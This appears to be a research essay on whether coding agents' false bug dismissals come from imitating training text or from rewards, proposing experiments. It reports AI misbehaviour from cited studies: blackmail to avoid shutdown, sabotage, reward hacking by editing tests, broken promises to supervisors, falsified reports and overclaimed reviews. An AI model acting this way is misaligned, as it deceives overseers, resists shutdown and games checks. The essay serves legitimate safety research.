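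Checkpoints also differ in how well they use the information in their prompts. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well models recall information given earlier in the prompt. In OLMo 2, failures fell from 194 in 400 for the base model to 58 after instruction tuning, and barely changed afterwards. But in an Olmo 3 model trained with reinforcement learning on code, accuracy when keeping track of ten items fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps.

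A model that loses track of a test result may say that the bug is gone when the test showed otherwise. If reinforcement learning makes models lose track more often, false dismissals could become more common even if no reward favoured them. A simple control is to ask each checkpoint, at the end of the same transcript, what the test showed, such as how many rows the script exported. Cases where the checkpoint answers wrongly are honest errors and belong in a separate count.

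A base model usually works with plain text, while later checkpoints use a format with special markers around each message and sometimes a section of reasoning. If each checkpoint is tested in its usual format, a difference in behavior could come from either the training or the format. If all are tested in plain text, the later ones are running in a format they are rarely used with. It is safest to test the later checkpoints in both formats and trust only the differences from the base model that appear in both.

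Comparisons between checkpoints also need to separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of changed weights. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* did this by running the Think checkpoints a second time with an empty reasoning section inserted in advance, so that they had to answer at once. The same test on bug reports could help show whether a checkpoint dismisses bugs only when it can't reason or because its reasoning leads it to, which are different problems.

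The closing instructions, which come between the evidence and the verdict, should also be identical everywhere. *Represented but misread* swapped internal states between checkpoints and found that, from the middle layers on, later training affected the answers through the positions after the text being judged. The instructions also shouldn't mention how many reports are stale. When prompts in that study stated how common each answer was, base models adjusted too little and most later checkpoints too much, so a remark like "most of these reports are out of date" would by itself create a difference between training stages.

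Checkpoints labelled "base" or "instruction-tuned" are increasingly likely to have had some indirect contact with rewards, through model-written training text. Olmo 3's developers put instruction data and reasoning traces into the last part of pre-training to prepare the model for later stages. Its Think line then learned from answers written by two RL-trained models. The instruction-tuning data for Meta's coding model included sessions from its own earlier rounds of reinforcement learning. If such a checkpoint dismisses bugs, it may have copied a habit that another model learned from rewards.

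Meta's earliest public checkpoint was trained on 3 million sessions, both successful and failed, in which other models tried to repair software. Meta had confirmed that tests were failing before each session, so any session that ended by declaring there was nothing to fix contained a false dismissal. How many sessions ended this way is unknown. A high rate of false dismissals in this checkpoint would point to imitation, but quite possibly of other agents rather than human maintainers.

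With Olmo 3, researchers can avoid part of this problem by using a released checkpoint from before training included instruction data. They can also search the training data for model-written dismissals of bug reports, though any recent collection of web text will still contain some model-written pages.

A checkpoint comparison can test the reward explanation only if the reward could have favoured false dismissals, and neither of these model families seems likely to meet that condition. The reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 covered mathematics, coding problems, instruction following and general chat, none of which requires an agent to decide whether a reported bug still exists. If Olmo 3's false dismissals didn't increase after this training, that would be only weak evidence about agents trained on bug reports.

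Meta trained on bug reports with a reward that should make false dismissals rarer. A patch that passes the hidden tests scores 1. A patch that fails scores 0 if it closely resembles the correct patch and −1 if it doesn't. An empty patch would presumably score −1, so dismissing a bug never scores higher than attempting a fix, and it scores lower than a near miss. If false dismissals became more common after this training, the cause would have to be something other than grading that favors dismissals, such as poorer recall or a habit that spread from other tasks.

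## Changing the text a model learns from

Comparing checkpoints can show when a habit appeared, but not which text the model learned it from. A base model that dismisses bugs may have learned this from maintainers, support forums or other agents' sessions. To find out, researchers have to change the text and retrain the model. Anthropic did something similar for a more dramatic behaviour than false dismissal.

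### Why Claude blackmailed people

In some fictional test scenarios, an AI agent could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's short account of the research, *Teaching Claude why*. In the longer version, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally encouraged blackmail. Another part of its training, such as the part that builds skills, might have done so. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned from pre-training text.

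They now think gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training at the time was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools. The equivalent for false dismissals is a habit the model learns from text and that later training never corrects.

To test this explanation, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on machine-written documents in the style of ordinary training text, a method called synthetic document finetuning. They then gave it a small set of general chat examples so that it could hold a conversation. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and others were stories about well-behaved AIs. A large collection of both kinds cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

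In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Kutasov and colleagues think that a different name separates the model from the character that safety training shaped, so it falls back on older expectations about how AIs behave.

Finally, they put four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning on tasks that train harmlessness. One version had seen only general examples, and the other three had first trained on the constitution documents. Anthropic reports that the versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better as training went on. The version without the documents also improved, which Kutasov and colleagues take as evidence that neither kind of training had caused the blackmail. In a separate test, a scaled-down version of Anthropic's alignment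 training lowered the rate only slightly before it levelled off, which fits the idea that safety training failed to reach an existing habit.

### A cure is not a cause

The fall from 65% to 19%, the most striking of these results, is poor evidence of where the blackmail came from, because other remedies worked too. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. This cut the average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios from 22% to about 1%. Adding unneeded tools and more varied instructions to the reinforcement learning tasks also helped a little. Since changes to pre-training text, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning all helped, the success of any one of them does not show that the blackmail came from that stage.

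OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) provides a better comparison. OpenAI trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training. On a blackmail test, both copies trained on the documents behaved better than the third, although the documents about good behaviour helped more. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more salient to the model. Kutasov and colleagues' 65% comes from a model that wasn't trained on their documents, so some of their improvement could also have come from the topic rather than from the good examples.

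Removing the suspected text is a more direct test of whether it was the cause. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in scenarios about AI. A model trained on unfiltered text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, while keeping that discussion and adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. The remedy therefore took away 36 points, although removing the suspected text took away only 14. Anyone who judged the cause by the success of the cure would have blamed that text for more than twice its effect. (Guessing would give 50%, so the 45% may also partly reflect a small model's confusion.)

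The best evidence for Kutasov and colleagues' conclusion is the 65% figure. It appears to come from a base model with only light training on general examples and no reinforcement learning of its own, so rewards weren't needed to produce blackmail at that stage. But the examples came from Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, and could have passed on habits that rewards had produced. The later test of reinforcement learning used only harmlessness tasks. The improvement on those tasks is evidence that safety training had not rewarded blackmail, but much weaker evidence that blackmail wasn't a side effect of training on, say, difficult coding problems.

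Even if the blackmail came from pre-training, it is unclear which text was responsible. Anthropic said on social media that it believed the source was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Simon Lermen objects in *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* (2026) that the research doesn't establish this. The discussion below the post includes two other explanations that fit the results. Claude may have drawn on stories about people blackmailing each other and cast itself as the disgruntled employee, or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. Training on many positive stories could overwhelm either tendency. One commenter replied that the stories still showed that pre-training text can affect behaviour even after later training, and that the best fix doesn't have to address the original cause.

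That reply seems right. If an agent dismissed fewer real bugs after training on documents about careful maintainers, imitation would become a more plausible explanation, but the habit could still have come from a reward.

### Pre-training without the dismissals

The most direct way to test for imitation would be to train the same small model from scratch on three versions of its training text. The first version is complete. The second omits every comment saying that a bug cannot be reproduced or is already fixed. The third, a control, keeps those comments but omits an equal amount of other comments from similar threads. Additional ordinary text replaces what was removed, so all three models train on the same number of tokens.

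The control matters because a model that has seen less bug discussion of any kind may be worse at understanding bugs. For the same reason, the researchers should not delete the trackers entirely. When they delete a comment explaining why someone closed an issue, they should also remove any marker showing that it was closed. Otherwise the model would see reports closed without explanation, which might teach it to dismiss them even more readily.

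Dismissals also appear in chat logs, forums and recorded agent sessions. If the researchers removed them only from the bug trackers and the model kept the habit, these other sources might explain why. The researchers should therefore filter all the training text, then have people read a sample of what is left to estimate how many dismissals the filter missed.

Small models can't reliably work as coding agents, so the main measure would be the share of false dismissals on frozen transcripts that contain no adequate check. The researchers should also measure how often each model predicts a dismissal in ordinary tracker threads, to see whether deleting the comments worked. These invented results would count strongly against imitation of the deleted comments:

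| Training text | Dismissals predicted in tracker threads | False dismissals in coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12% | 10% |
| Without dismissals | 2% | 10% |
| Without other comments | 12% | 10% |

Here the model no longer predicts that maintainers will dismiss bugs, but it dismisses them just as often in coding sessions. If the middle figure in the last column were 4%, the deleted comments would account for 6 of the 10 points in models of this kind. If deleting the comments had hardly changed the model's predictions in tracker threads, the experiment would be inconclusive, because the model must have learned the same pattern elsewhere.

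The main obstacle is computing time. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors, too long for them to repeat runs and see how much the results varied by chance. Training time grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens should take only about 500 hours, and three runs of each version would take under 5,000 in total. But such a small model might not understand the transcripts, so researchers would first have to check that it dismisses fewer bugs when the transcript shows the failure.

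Tice and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning, though the differences between their models persisted through instruction tuning and preference tuning. A study of coding agents should give all three versions the same reinforcement learning and measure them again. If deleting the comments made a difference before this stage but not after it, imitation would not explain false dismissals in agents trained this way.

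### Careful and careless maintainers

Continuing to train an existing base model on new documents takes much less compute than training a new one. Researchers would write two sets of tracker threads about the same bugs. In one set, the maintainer follows the reported steps, tries another version, posts the output and then closes the report. In the other, the maintainer closes it immediately. Both sets should have the same reports, closing phrases and share of reports closed, and researchers can add other discussion to the shorter threads to match their length.

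*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, used a similar pair of document sets. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other described it as never doing so, and the relevant keywords appeared with similar frequency in both. In their largest model, the first set raised reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% and the second lowered it to 3.5%. Both sets covered the same topic, so the topic alone can't explain these opposite effects.

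Several details could spoil such a comparison for bug reports:

- **Show the work.** The documents should be complete threads, not essays about good maintenance. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that documents taught rules less effectively when they only described the rules and did not show anyone applying them.
- **Avoid denials.** *research note on negated reward hacking* cites research suggesting that a model can come to believe a claim from documents that call it false. A sentence such as "good maintainers never close a report without checking" might therefore teach the wrong lesson.
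- **Use the same writer.** *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that machine-written examples could pass on misaligned behaviour even after the removal of harmful actions, and that the effect could depend on which model had written them. The same model should write both sets, from nearly identical instructions.

The control group would train on an equal amount of tracker discussion in which nobody closes a report. The researchers should also keep a copy of the model with no added documents. They would then run full coding sessions on bugs known to be present, and measure how often the agent falsely dismisses the report and how often it runs a test that covers the reported condition. The table shows three possible patterns, again with invented rates of false dismissal.

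| What the documents do | No documents | Threads without closures | Careful maintainers | Careless maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents copy the maintainers | 10% | 10% | 5% | 16% |
| Any discussion of closing reports makes agents more careful | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nothing carries over to coding sessions | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A study that tested only documents about careful maintainers could not distinguish the first two rows. The second row resembles OpenAI's blackmail result, in which documents about bad behaviour also helped. The third row would be evidence against imitation, provided the model had learned from the documents. Researchers can check this by giving the model new tracker threads and seeing whether it continues them with careful or careless closures.

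Asking the model how it handles bug reports would not be enough. Baines and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning trading crews. They then finetuned it on examples in which the charter and maximum profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Another copy, finetuned on a set in which 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit over the charter, followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet both copies discussed and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation.

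That result also shows how easily later training can hide the effect of earlier text, and reinforcement learning can hide it too. In a different model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when finetuning used examples, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

The effect of changing the text can also appear only after later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical later finetuning can adopt different values because of the documents they were trained on beforehand. So this experiment, like a checkpoint comparison, needs measurements before and after each later stage. Equal rates of false dismissal at every measurement would be much stronger evidence against imitation than equal rates at just one.

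Studies disagree about how much of the effect survives reinforcement learning. The gains Kutasov and colleagues found persisted, whereas the differences OpenAI found mostly disappeared except on questions that resembled the documents. One likely reason is that Kutasov and colleagues used harmlessness tasks, which encouraged the same behavior as their documents, while OpenAI trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. Training a coding agent is more like OpenAI's experiment, so the influence of tracker documents could well fade.

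A large difference between the careful and careless versions would show that tracker text can cause false dismissals. That result might not explain false dismissals by the agents people already use, because comments concentrated late in training may have effects that scattered comments do not. Deleting real comments from the pre-training data avoids that problem.

### Tracing a reply back to its training text

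Instead of changing the text, researchers could try to find the examples behind a particular reply. This is the aim of training data attribution. Ideally, they would delete one document, train the model again and see whether the reply became less likely. Since that is far too expensive to do for every document, many methods estimate the result with influence functions:

influence of document d on reply q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

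L is the loss, which is lower when the model assigns a text a higher probability. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change, and its inverse adjusts the comparison for this. A high score means that learning from the document should have made the reply more likely.

For large models, even this estimate is difficult. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that inverting the Hessian was intractable at its scale. It instead retrieves training passages that resemble the output and describes the result as a proxy rather than a causal account. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies in which influence functions were fragile and inaccurate on larger networks.

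Stock phrases such as "works for me" are also hard to trace to the documents that taught them, because thousands of documents contain them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such repetition by finetuning a model on invented facts, so that the documents teaching each fact were known. When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When 50 documents taught the same fact in different words, it found less than 10%. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the format of the test questions reduced TRAK's success to almost zero. Tracker comments present both difficulties, since many say the same thing and many others only look similar.

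Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to words that the model already predicts confidently. If p is the probability it gives a word, the usual gradient contains a factor of 1 − p. For the last word of a stock phrase, p might be 0.99, so the factor shrinks that word's contribution to a hundredth. When they removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, the share of correct documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. But a method that can trace an invented fact may not be able to trace a habit. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to trace style as well as facts. The method adjusts the model towards and away from a generated text and measures how the model's loss on the training examples changes.

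For false dismissals, it makes sense to add up the influence of whole groups of documents, such as dismissals in trackers, dismissals in agent sessions and other bug comments, and compare it with their influence on correct dismissals by the same model in the same words. The comparison matters because maintainers' comments will probably influence any reply that says "could not reproduce", whether or not it is true. If they influence false and correct dismissals equally, they may have supplied the phrase without teaching the agent to use it wrongly.

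The method also needs a test with a known answer. Researchers could plant a few hundred threads that teach a small model to dismiss one unusual kind of bug, then check whether the method finds them. Finally, they should retrain the model twice, once without the highest-ranked tracker comments that dismiss bugs and once without an equal number of randomly chosen ones. If the method finds the planted threads, but removing the highest-ranked comments reduces false dismissals no more than removing the random ones, that would be evidence against the imitation explanation.

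Researchers should choose their methods in advance, as with prompt experiments. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could try several methods and report only the one that supports a preferred claim.

Behaviour is even harder to trace to rewards than to text. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a critical gap in attribution research. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour during reinforcement learning and tried to find the training steps responsible. Ranking the steps by the size of their gradients, without considering the behaviour, did more than four times as well as chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. Researchers tracing a false dismissal today can therefore search the text much more effectively than the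 rewards. A text search always ranks something first, so it will turn up some maintainer's comment even if the agent learned to dismiss the bug because of a reward.

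## Changing the reward or the model's beliefs about it

A developer can test the reward explanation directly by changing the reward, retraining the agent and counting false dismissals again. Another experiment needs fewer resources: it keeps the same reward and changes what the model believes about its grader. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a lab that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published an experiment of this second kind on coding style and honesty in July 2026. The two experiments test different things, because a reward can teach a model a habit without giving it any belief about rewards.

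### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt worked poorly, because a capable model may recognise the test and do what it thinks the testers want, so the paper uses synthetic document finetuning instead.

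They trained two copies of the same model on machine-written articles, memos and manuals about coding style. In the first copy's documents, graders give higher scores to list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents swap the two preferences. Both copies then write code, and the researchers calculate

grader gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

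where f is a feature such as list comprehensions, and R is the share of answers that contain it. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with users has a negative gap.

The documents describe two parties with conflicting preferences because early trials that described only one party's preference gave useless results. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that a fictional EU regulation required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to obey EU law, and started writing comprehensions. A model might likewise adopt the grader's style because it assumes that users want the same thing.

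The documents also never show a model following anyone's preference. If they did, the copies could imitate that behavior, and the test could not distinguish imitation from reward-seeking.

Rates near 0 or 100% have little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds:

Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

For rates of 70% and 40%, this is 0.85 + 0.41, or about 1.25.

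### The gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints from a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning before any safety training. They used three style features and four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law). For each checkpoint, they finetuned 36 copies, one for each combination of style feature, pair of parties and direction within the pair.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap against each of the three other parties rose between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The estimated probability of a rise was 1.000 for each. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents of any kind.

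The rise was clear on short Python problems but less certain on a set of practice exercises that the model solved as an agent, where the probability of a rise was only 60 to 81%, depending on the other party. Those exercises are closer to ordinary bug fixing than most of the other tests are, so it is uncertain how far the trend applies to bug reports.

Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The agent needed a certain tool to complete a coding job but first had to promise a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise.

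| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The choice of documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late checkpoint. A second test, in which the agent could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

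These results are the closest to false dismissal because they concern what an agent tells people about a task it can't honestly finish. But a false dismissal leaves the task undone, so an agent that believed graders reward finishing at any cost might dismiss fewer bugs and claim more repairs that don't work.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that graders reward finishing, which would make sense if it already expected graders to reward finishing. At the early checkpoint, though, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, probably because both discuss honesty at length. The difference between the two copies is therefore easier to interpret than the change in either one.

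### Does the gap measure reward-seeking?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack on coding tasks. Both had learned to edit the tests used to grade them. With this training, the average grader gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had picked up the hacking more strongly.

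They also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, as the original model had.

The most serious rival explanation for the rise in o3 is that later checkpoints remembered the documents better. They mentioned the documents' claims more often in their reasoning, even when the reasoning was equally long. The rise remained when the researchers kept only answers that recalled a preference correctly. But on the ten tests they added to their original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the control relies on few cases there.

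Another problem, which the filter doesn't solve, is that the o3 checkpoints almost never mentioned in their reasoning what users or the leadership wanted. A model that remembers only the grader's preference hasn't knowingly chosen the grader over the user. The gap still shows that the grader's preference influences behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would resolve a conflict it was aware of.

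### A habit with no belief behind it

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, points out that a model can reward-hack without reasoning about reward. It might have learned a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped.

A dismissal habit could be just as narrow. A length penalty on failed attempts, for example, could train an agent to dismiss obscure bugs without the agent learning that a grader exists. The agent might then falsely dismiss 30% of obscure bugs regardless of what it had read about graders, so its grader gap would be zero even though the reward had caused all of those dismissals.

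A large gap can mislead too. As o3 reasoned more about grading during the same part of its training, OpenAI also saw it search its environment for a grader more often. Yet the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low. So a model can become sensitive to graders without often being rewarded for cheating. Such a model might dismiss bugs because it wrongly believes that graders accept this, even though no grader ever accepted it.

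### Documents about bug reports

To adapt the method, researchers would write two sets of documents about how graders and users respond to bug-fixing agents, one for each copy of the model. The first set would describe graders who accept a "cannot reproduce" verdict without a supporting test, and users who want to see the evidence. The second would describe graders who reject unsupported verdicts, and users who are happy with a quick answer. Both sets should use the stock phrases equally often, and neither should describe an agent or a maintainer closing a report.

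Both copies would then work on bugs known to be present, and the researchers would count how often each copy dismissed a bug without adequate grounds. A third copy should train on the same amount of text about something unrelated, because this kind of finetuning can weaken existing habits. After training on the documents about coding style, Redwood's reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b edited test files in only 2% of attempts, no more than the original model did, although it still exploited an impossible test in other ways.

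Here are some invented results for checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning:

| Documents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Graders accept unsupported verdicts | 9% | 30% |
| Graders reject unsupported verdicts | 7% | 6% |
| Unrelated text | 8% | 28% |

The gap grows from 2 points to 24, so beliefs about the grader affect the later checkpoint's behavior much more than the earlier one's. With unrelated text, the later checkpoint behaves almost as if it had been told that graders accept these verdicts, which suggests that it already believed this. If all three rates were 28% after reinforcement learning, beliefs about the grader would not be causing the dismissals, though the reward could still have taught the habit directly.

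A gap near zero could also mean that the model failed to recall the documents while coding. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often answer direct questions about the documents but didn't use the information in coding tasks, and they suspect that longer tasks make this worse. Small gaps also need caution because results spread over 4 to 6 points when the researchers repeated one finetune five times with slightly different samples of documents.

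An easier experiment than changing the reward is to train a model on documents that present unsupported dismissals as unacceptable, then see whether reinforcement learning still produces them. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives a reason to distrust this substitute. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws, and then let it learn to cheat on coding problems. They wanted to stop the cheating from spreading into other misbehaviour.

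The model endorsed the new view, even when challenged in a debate. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of general misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without reading the documents. Putting the same message in the training prompt prevented the misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny think that documents can create new associations but have unpredictable effects when they contradict old ones. A model trained on millions of issue threads already has many associations with closing bug reports, so documents are better for probing a finished checkpoint than for steering its later training.

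### Three rewards from one checkpoint

The direct test starts from a single checkpoint that has not yet had reinforcement learning on bug reports. Researchers train copies of it on the same tasks, for the same number of steps, with one of three rewards:

- **Tests only.** Hidden tests decide the score, and the final message counts for nothing.
- **Tests and a report reader.** A language model also reads the agent's final message, and adds 0.3 if it finds the message credible.
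- **Verified abstention.** The agent gets credit for leaving the code alone only if the report is stale and the agent has shown this with a valid test.

About a fifth of the reports should be stale, because Gloaguen and colleagues found errors in both directions, and a model trained only on real bugs can earn a high reward by never dismissing a report. Adding stale reports is not enough, because hidden tests also pass when an agent makes a harmless edit to correct code. Under all three rewards, an agent that edits the program when the report is stale should therefore lose the points for the tests.

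| What happens | Tests only | Tests and report reader | Verified abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bug, fixed | 1 | 1 or 1.3 | 1 |
| Real bug, failed patch | 0 | 0 or 0.3 | 0 |
| Real bug, dismissed | 0 | 0 or 0.3 | 0 |
| Stale report, dismissed after a valid test | 1 | 1 or 1.3 | 1 |
| Stale report, dismissed without one | 1 | 1 or 1.3 | 0 |
| Stale report, code edited | 0 | 0 or 0.3 | 0 |

**Checking an abstention.** The grader can keep a copy of the program from before the fix. A valid test fails on that copy and passes on the current version. For the missing-row bug, a test that exports ten rows passes on both versions and gets no reward, while one that exports 1,000 rows fails on the old version and passes on the current one. This check doesn't suit intermittent bugs, which are best left out.

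*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows why the verification is essential. The paper describes a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer. When declining to answer got no reward, the model declined 1.7% of the time. When declining got a flat reward of 0.05, it declined 99.9% of the time and got nothing right. Presumably the model found so few right answers early in training that a small but certain reward was worth more than trying.

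In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) replaced 10% of the maths problems used in training with unanswerable ones, and rewarded "I don't know" only on those. In three of four models, the rate of correct refusals on new unanswerable problems rose from at most 2% to between 73% and 90%. The smallest model barely changed. Accuracy on ordinary problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less.

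However, accuracy alone can hide false refusals. If a model declines a problem it would have got wrong anyway, its accuracy stays the same. In bug fixing, those cases are the hard bugs, where a reward is most likely to favour false dismissals. The experiment therefore has to count false dismissals separately from failed repairs.

**Choosing the report reader.** This reward tests the explanation only if it can actually favour a false dismissal. Let w be the reader's bonus, p the agent's chance of fixing the bug, q the chance that the reader believes a false dismissal, and f the chance that it believes a report of a failed patch. If the reader believes every report of a genuine fix, dismissing a real bug earns more than trying when

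w × q > p × (1 + w) + (1 − p) × w × f

With a bonus of 0.3, q at 60% and f at 30%, this holds only for bugs the agent fixes less than about 7% of the time. If q is no higher than f, it never holds. Researchers should therefore have the reader score a few hundred saved reports before training, and include enough hard bugs.

A grader that sees only the final message is the easiest to fool. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that failing a good attempt wastes a sample, but passing a bad one does more harm because it can make training select for bad behaviour.

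A useful variation is to give the reader a record of what the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used a program to list, from the logs, which files an agent had opened during a review. A language model then compared the agent's report with that list. Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. For bug reports, a similar program would record whether the agent had run any command that tested the reported condition. If false dismissals increased with the reader that sees only the message, but not with the reader that sees this record, the likely cause would be that the first reader accepts claims without evidence.

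*LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, lists several ways in which rewards failed to reflect the agents' work. Before the developers added defences, agents read the project's history in 4.6 to 20.5% of cases, so the developers now reduce the history to a single entry while the agent works. This would also stop an agent from identifying a stale bug report just by finding the fix in the history. The developers also stopped giving a score of zero when the project failed to build. In a broken environment, "I could not reproduce this" may be honest, and a zero would punish the agent for saying so.

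If training with the report reader causes the habit, agents trained with it should falsely dismiss bugs more often than agents trained with tests alone, mainly on the hardest bugs. If the habit comes from imitation and the reader has no effect, the two rates should be about the same.

Comparing tests alone with verified abstention is meant to isolate a different influence, the credit for dismissing stale reports without checking them. When a fifth of the reports are stale, blind dismissal earns more reward than attempting a fix for any kind of bug that the agent fixes less than 25% of the time. Verified abstention removes that incentive, but it also trains the agent to run a test first, so a fall in false dismissals wouldn't prove that the unchecked credit had caused them.

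One training run per reward is not enough. Jose and Stastny ran each condition four or five times, and some runs never learned to cheat. With four runs per reward, if the reader made no difference, every run with it would still have a higher rate than every run without it once in 70 times by chance. With three runs per reward, this would happen once in 20 times.

Twelve runs should be feasible for a small model. Song and colleagues needed about 150 GPU hours per run for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and *Abstain-R1* (2026), which also trained a model to decline unanswerable questions, reports about 20 hours for one with 3 billion. Coding agents will need considerably more GPU time, because each attempt can involve dozens of commands.

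The starting checkpoint may matter as much as the reward. When Zhang and colleagues made 30% of the training questions unanswerable, a model with no earlier practice at searching declined 52.2% of test questions after training, while a copy that had first learned from 5,000 worked examples declined only 1.8%. The experiment would therefore show how these rewards affect one checkpoint. To find out whether a reward caused an agent already in use to dismiss bugs wrongly, its developer would have to retrain it from its own earlier checkpoint, using its actual reward with the suspected feature removed.

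### Crossing the text with the reward

If the effect of the reward depends on what the model has read, researchers have to vary both. Jose and Stastny did this by training models with and without their documents, on problems that allowed cheating and on repaired versions that didn't. The models that had both the documents and the chance to cheat became the most misaligned.

Khalifa and colleagues kept the reward the same and varied the text more finely. They gave three small models 2,000 worked examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. After the same reinforcement learning, two of the models cheated about 19% and 40% of the time with the 5% share, and 45 to 52% of the time with the larger shares. The third reached about 80% with every share, but took longer when fewer examples showed cheating.

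The examples may also have determined how the models cheated. A model that had seen such examples disabled the check, as in the examples. A different model, which learned to cheat from the reward alone, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

For false dismissals, the crossed experiment would train four versions of one agent. All would read the same amount of tracker discussion, with or without dismissals, and then train with sound tests alone or with the credulous report reader added. Suppose they falsely dismiss the following shares of the same real bugs (the numbers are invented):

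| Training text | Reward doesn't pay for dismissals | Reward pays for dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Without tracker dismissals | 4% | 10% |
| With tracker dismissals | 12% | 35% |

The text alone adds 8 points and the reward alone adds 6. The joint part, which needs both, is 17 points:

35 − 12 − 10 + 4 = 17

Part of this is expected if the text and the reward each multiply the odds of a dismissal. The text alone multiplies them by 3.27 and the reward alone by 2.67, so together they would raise the rate from 4% to 26.7%. That accounts for nearly 9 of the 17 points and leaves about 8 to explain. One possibility is that without the tracker text, the model dismissed some kinds of bug so rarely during training that the reward had nothing to strengthen.

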